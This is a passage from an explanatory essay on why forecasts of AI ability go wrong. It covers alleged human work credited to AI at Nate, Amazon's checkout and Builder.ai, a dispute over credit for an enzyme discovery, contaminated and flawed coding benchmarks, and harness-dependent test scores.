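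Forecasts of general ability remain the hardest to score, but one can sometimes check their assumptions. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, at Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford enough computing power to train an AI comparable to a human brain. Her median estimate was 2052, which she changed to 2040 two years later. In a later assessment, quoted by a reader under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Alexander found that she had been nearly right about the price of computing and how much companies would spend. But she had assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second.

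Other forecasts will be hard to score even when their date arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts every month. *Introducing LEAP* reports the panel's first results, including a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. If AI has done only two of these by then, people will disagree about whether the scenario has come true. One reader has already argued that the summary misreports the panel's answers.

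The 2022 tournament avoided part of this problem by naming a judge. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Researchers disagree about whether it already exists. In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 of them about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such a system already existed, while 3.9% said that nobody could ever build one.

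## 2016–2026: human work credited to machines, and test scores that mislead

A forecast of what machines will do starts from what they can do now, so a mistake about the present carries into the forecast, as it did in AI 2027's estimate of how much AI would speed up research. Such a mistake can arise because people secretly do work that a company credits to a machine, as they did inside the Turk. It can also arise without deception, when a test gives the wrong idea of what a machine can do.

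### Nate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018. Its shopping app was supposed to let customers buy anything from any online shop with a single tap. Once a customer chose a pair of shoes, for example, Nate's AI would select the size, fill in the address and payment details, and confirm the order.

In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. The office alleged in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre had completed the purchases by hand. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American investment regulator, sued him at the same time.

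According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 about the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". He replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most. The SEC alleges that people were placing virtually every order. Although the investor had asked about the current rate, Saniger's answer assumed a hypothetical set of users who represented "the entire world". Within five weeks, two venture capital funds had invested $4 million each. In June 2021, as Nate was raising about $34 million more, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

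An employee of one of the funds did test the app by buying something, and the purchase went through. But according to the SEC, Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations to complete the orders. He also gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that staff could deal promptly with anything those people bought later. A successful purchase therefore did not show that the app had completed it automatically. Prosecutors also say that Saniger restricted access to an internal display of the automation rate and told employees that the figures were a trade secret.

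In autumn 2021 Nate added bots, simple programs that could buy only from websites they had been trained on. The bots probably explain the wider range in Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'*, which quotes earlier press reports that people handled between 60% and 100% of the year's transactions.

These are allegations, and Saniger is presumed innocent. There seems to have been no plea or verdict by October 2026. If the government is right, investors who thought Nate had only the last few per cent of the work left to automate were wrong, because it had automated almost none.

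### Amazon's checkout

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and weight sensors to work out what shoppers take from the shelves, and charges them after they leave. In April 2024, when Amazon was removing it from most of its Fresh grocery stores, a story spread that the system was really a thousand people in India watching the customers. Gizmodo's *Amazon Fresh 'Just Walk Out'* reported that the system had needed human reviewers for "roughly 70%" of customers in 2022.

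Both numbers came from Theo Wayt, a reporter at The Information, who had published them almost a year earlier to little notice. He later explained his original findings in *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*. In mid-2022 Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India whose jobs included labelling images and video to train the system and double-checking some transactions. There were about 700 reviews for every 1,000 sales, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board. Amazon had been aiming for 20 to 50 per 1,000.

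At 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, reviewers may have checked fewer than 70% of customers. Wayt told KUOW, in *Is Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' technology powered by AI*, that a review could concern someone who picked up an item and put it back, so one shopping trip might need several reviews. If 140 out of 1,000 customers each needed five, they would account for all 700 reviews, and the other 860 customers would have needed none.

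Amazon (2024) called the reports untrue. It wrote that its staff labelled shopping data to improve the system but "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". In Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024), Jon Jenkins, the vice president in charge, conceded that a team of "way less than 1,000" people helped check receipts in "a small percentage of cases".

This rebuttal answers the viral story but mostly doesn't contradict Wayt's. By his own summary, he reported that people checked some transactions, not that they watched shoppers live, and Amazon admits to the checking. Wayt and Amazon still disagree about the size of the team. Amazon also says the share of sales needing review has fallen since 2022, but the published accounts give no newer figure, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

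Just Walk Out differed from the Turk because its cameras and software did a real part of the work. But if the 2022 figure is right, the system needed between 14 and 35 times as much human checking as Amazon had planned. Shoppers could not have guessed this, except perhaps from receipts that arrived hours late. In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close its own Go and Fresh stores, according to Storyboard18's *Amazon to shut Go and Fresh stores*. It blamed the economics of the stores, so the closures are weak evidence of how well the checkout worked. Amazon still offers the system to other businesses, such as concession stands in stadiums.

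### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company once valued at $1.5 billion, promised customers that AI would produce their apps. In May 2025 it announced it was going bankrupt. Within weeks, news sites were reporting that 700 engineers in India had done the work credited to its chatbot, Natasha. Mousicos (2025), in *AI Chatbot Turns Out to Be 700 Engineers in India*, wrote that the company had reportedly hired them to pose as the chatbot.

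Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, had published the same story. He then talked to several former Builder.ai engineers, and a week later he withdrew it, telling readers in *The Pulse #137* that he had been wrong to report that the company faked its product in this way (Orosz, 2025).

Some early investors in Builder.ai paid a forensic firm in Mumbai, MZM Analytics, to investigate the company. According to Aaj Tak's *कैसे डूबा Builder.ai?*, a Hindi news article, the firm found that Builder.ai's accounts were not fully in order, but that its disputed business with an Indian company, VerSe, had involved real work. The firm blamed the collapse mainly on a debt to another company, Talkdesk, that management had kept from investors and lenders for months. When the debt became known, lenders took their money from the company's accounts. In December 2025 the Delhi High Court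 cancelled an arrest warrant for the founder, Sachin Duggal, and noted that investigators in the case had treated him as a witness, not an accused person.

Nobody has proved that 700 engineers impersonated Natasha, and the people best placed to know deny it. Neither their denial nor the forensic report, which was mainly about money, establishes how much of the work the AI did. Engineers may want to defend a product they built, and Builder.ai could have exaggerated its AI without anyone pretending to be a chatbot. But many people accepted the more dramatic version because it resembled cases they already knew. Kasparov made a similar mistake in 1997, when he suspected that a human had intervened in Deep Blue's moves. People who suspect hidden operators everywhere will underestimate what machines can do, and their forecasts will be too low.

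### Who discovered the enzymes?

On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that Anthropic was crediting its model, Claude, with part of a scientific discovery. A research group in Copenhagen objected. The group said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times.

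The two statements can both be true. Anthropic said that Claude had *helped*, which leaves room for other people's work, and a group can study something for years and still miss a step that somebody else finds. The disagreement is about how much Claude contributed. Claude may have repeated what the group told it or built on those findings, or what the group shared may have had no effect on the result Anthropic announced. Each side has an interest in the answer, since Anthropic sells Claude and scientists depend on credit for their discoveries.

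The enzyme discovery shows a great deal about whether machines can do science if the model made it without the group's help, but very little if the model repeated a finding. Until somebody establishes which happened, the discovery is weak evidence for predicting what AI will discover next.

### Faulty questions and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified is the set of programming problems on which two groups of forecasters overestimated models' scores in 2025. Its scores can mislead even when no one cheats. Each problem comes from a real software project. The model has to repair a fault, and automatic tests check whether the repair works.

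On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), and The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, describe two faults:

- Leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model may then remember a repair it couldn't have worked out, which makes its score too high.
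- Some of the tests reject correct repairs, which makes the score too low. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them.

Unstated test requirements and memorized solutions can together reward memory over skill. For example, a test might require an error message in exact words that the problem never mentions. A model that remembered the original fix would pass, while a programmer who fixed the bug but worded the message differently would fail.

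The 138 problems were 27.6% of the benchmark's 500, and about 82 of the 138 had flawed tests. If those tests had rejected every correct repair, a model that hadn't memorized the answers could have solved at most 418 problems, or 83.6%. Both groups of forecasters had expected more than that in 2025. The real ceiling was probably higher, because a flawed test may still accept some correct repairs. Even so, flawed tests may have made progress look slower than it was.

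The two faults can also offset each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model can repair 400 of the 500 bugs, or 80%. If flawed tests reject 30 of its correct repairs, and it has memorized the answers to 25 bugs it could not have repaired, it scores 395, or 79%. That score is nearly right only by luck, and a new version of the benchmark that fixed just one of the faults would give a worse estimate.

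### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games that players have to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize obtained the two scores by running the same model with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each situation, records what has happened and passes on the model's moves. It matters in a long game because a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so something has to determine which text it keeps. The lower score came from a standard harness that does not favour any company, and the higher one from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed for managing this text.

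OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning that there is almost nothing left to gain on it. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other companies' models. Both positions are reasonable because the two scores are useful for different purposes. The higher score shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's own tools. The lower one may understate its ability, as a memory test would if the examiner took away a person's notes, but comparing Astra with a rival requires using the same harness for both.

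Mixing scores from different harnesses would be a mistake. If a forecaster drew a line through earlier scores from the standard harness and ended it at the 99.9% from a different one, 37 points of the rise would come from the change of harness. Chess ratings of language models also depend partly on how the tester presents the game.

### Checks that apply to both

The boys in Baltimore found the Turk's operator by looking when the exhibitor did not expect it. An investor in Nate could have done the same by ordering through a friend whose address was not on the VIP list. But that order might still have gone through, because people were completing the ordinary orders too. Testing the speed of orders would have revealed more. Saniger had told one fund that an order took ten seconds on average, and a few hundred contractors could not have kept up that pace if several thousand orders had arrived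 in the same minute.

An inspector can also miss human workers by looking in the wrong place. Searching an Amazon store would not have revealed the reviewers in India, just as searching Mephisto would not have revealed its operator, who controlled it from elsewhere.

Testing a machine on new problems can reveal prepared answers, but it is less useful for detecting hidden human help. A challenger who brought his own position would have spoiled Maelzel's trick with the prepared endgames, but would not have exposed a good player inside the chest, who could handle new positions. For AI, new problems are mainly useful for detecting remembered answers. Testers can write them after a model's training has ended and keep the solutions private. They should also read some of the answers marked wrong, because a new test can reject correct work as easily as an old one can.

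The most direct check is a record of which work people did and which the machine did, and it is more convincing if an outsider holds it. Nate had such a record in the display that Saniger allegedly kept from most of his staff, and an investor could have required access to it before investing. Amazon could publish how many sales now need a human review.

To judge who deserves credit for the enzyme result, an outsider would need the Copenhagen group's dated notes and everything people gave Claude before it produced the result. Most of the credit belongs to the group if that material already contained the main finding, but Anthropic has a much stronger claim if Claude supplied it.
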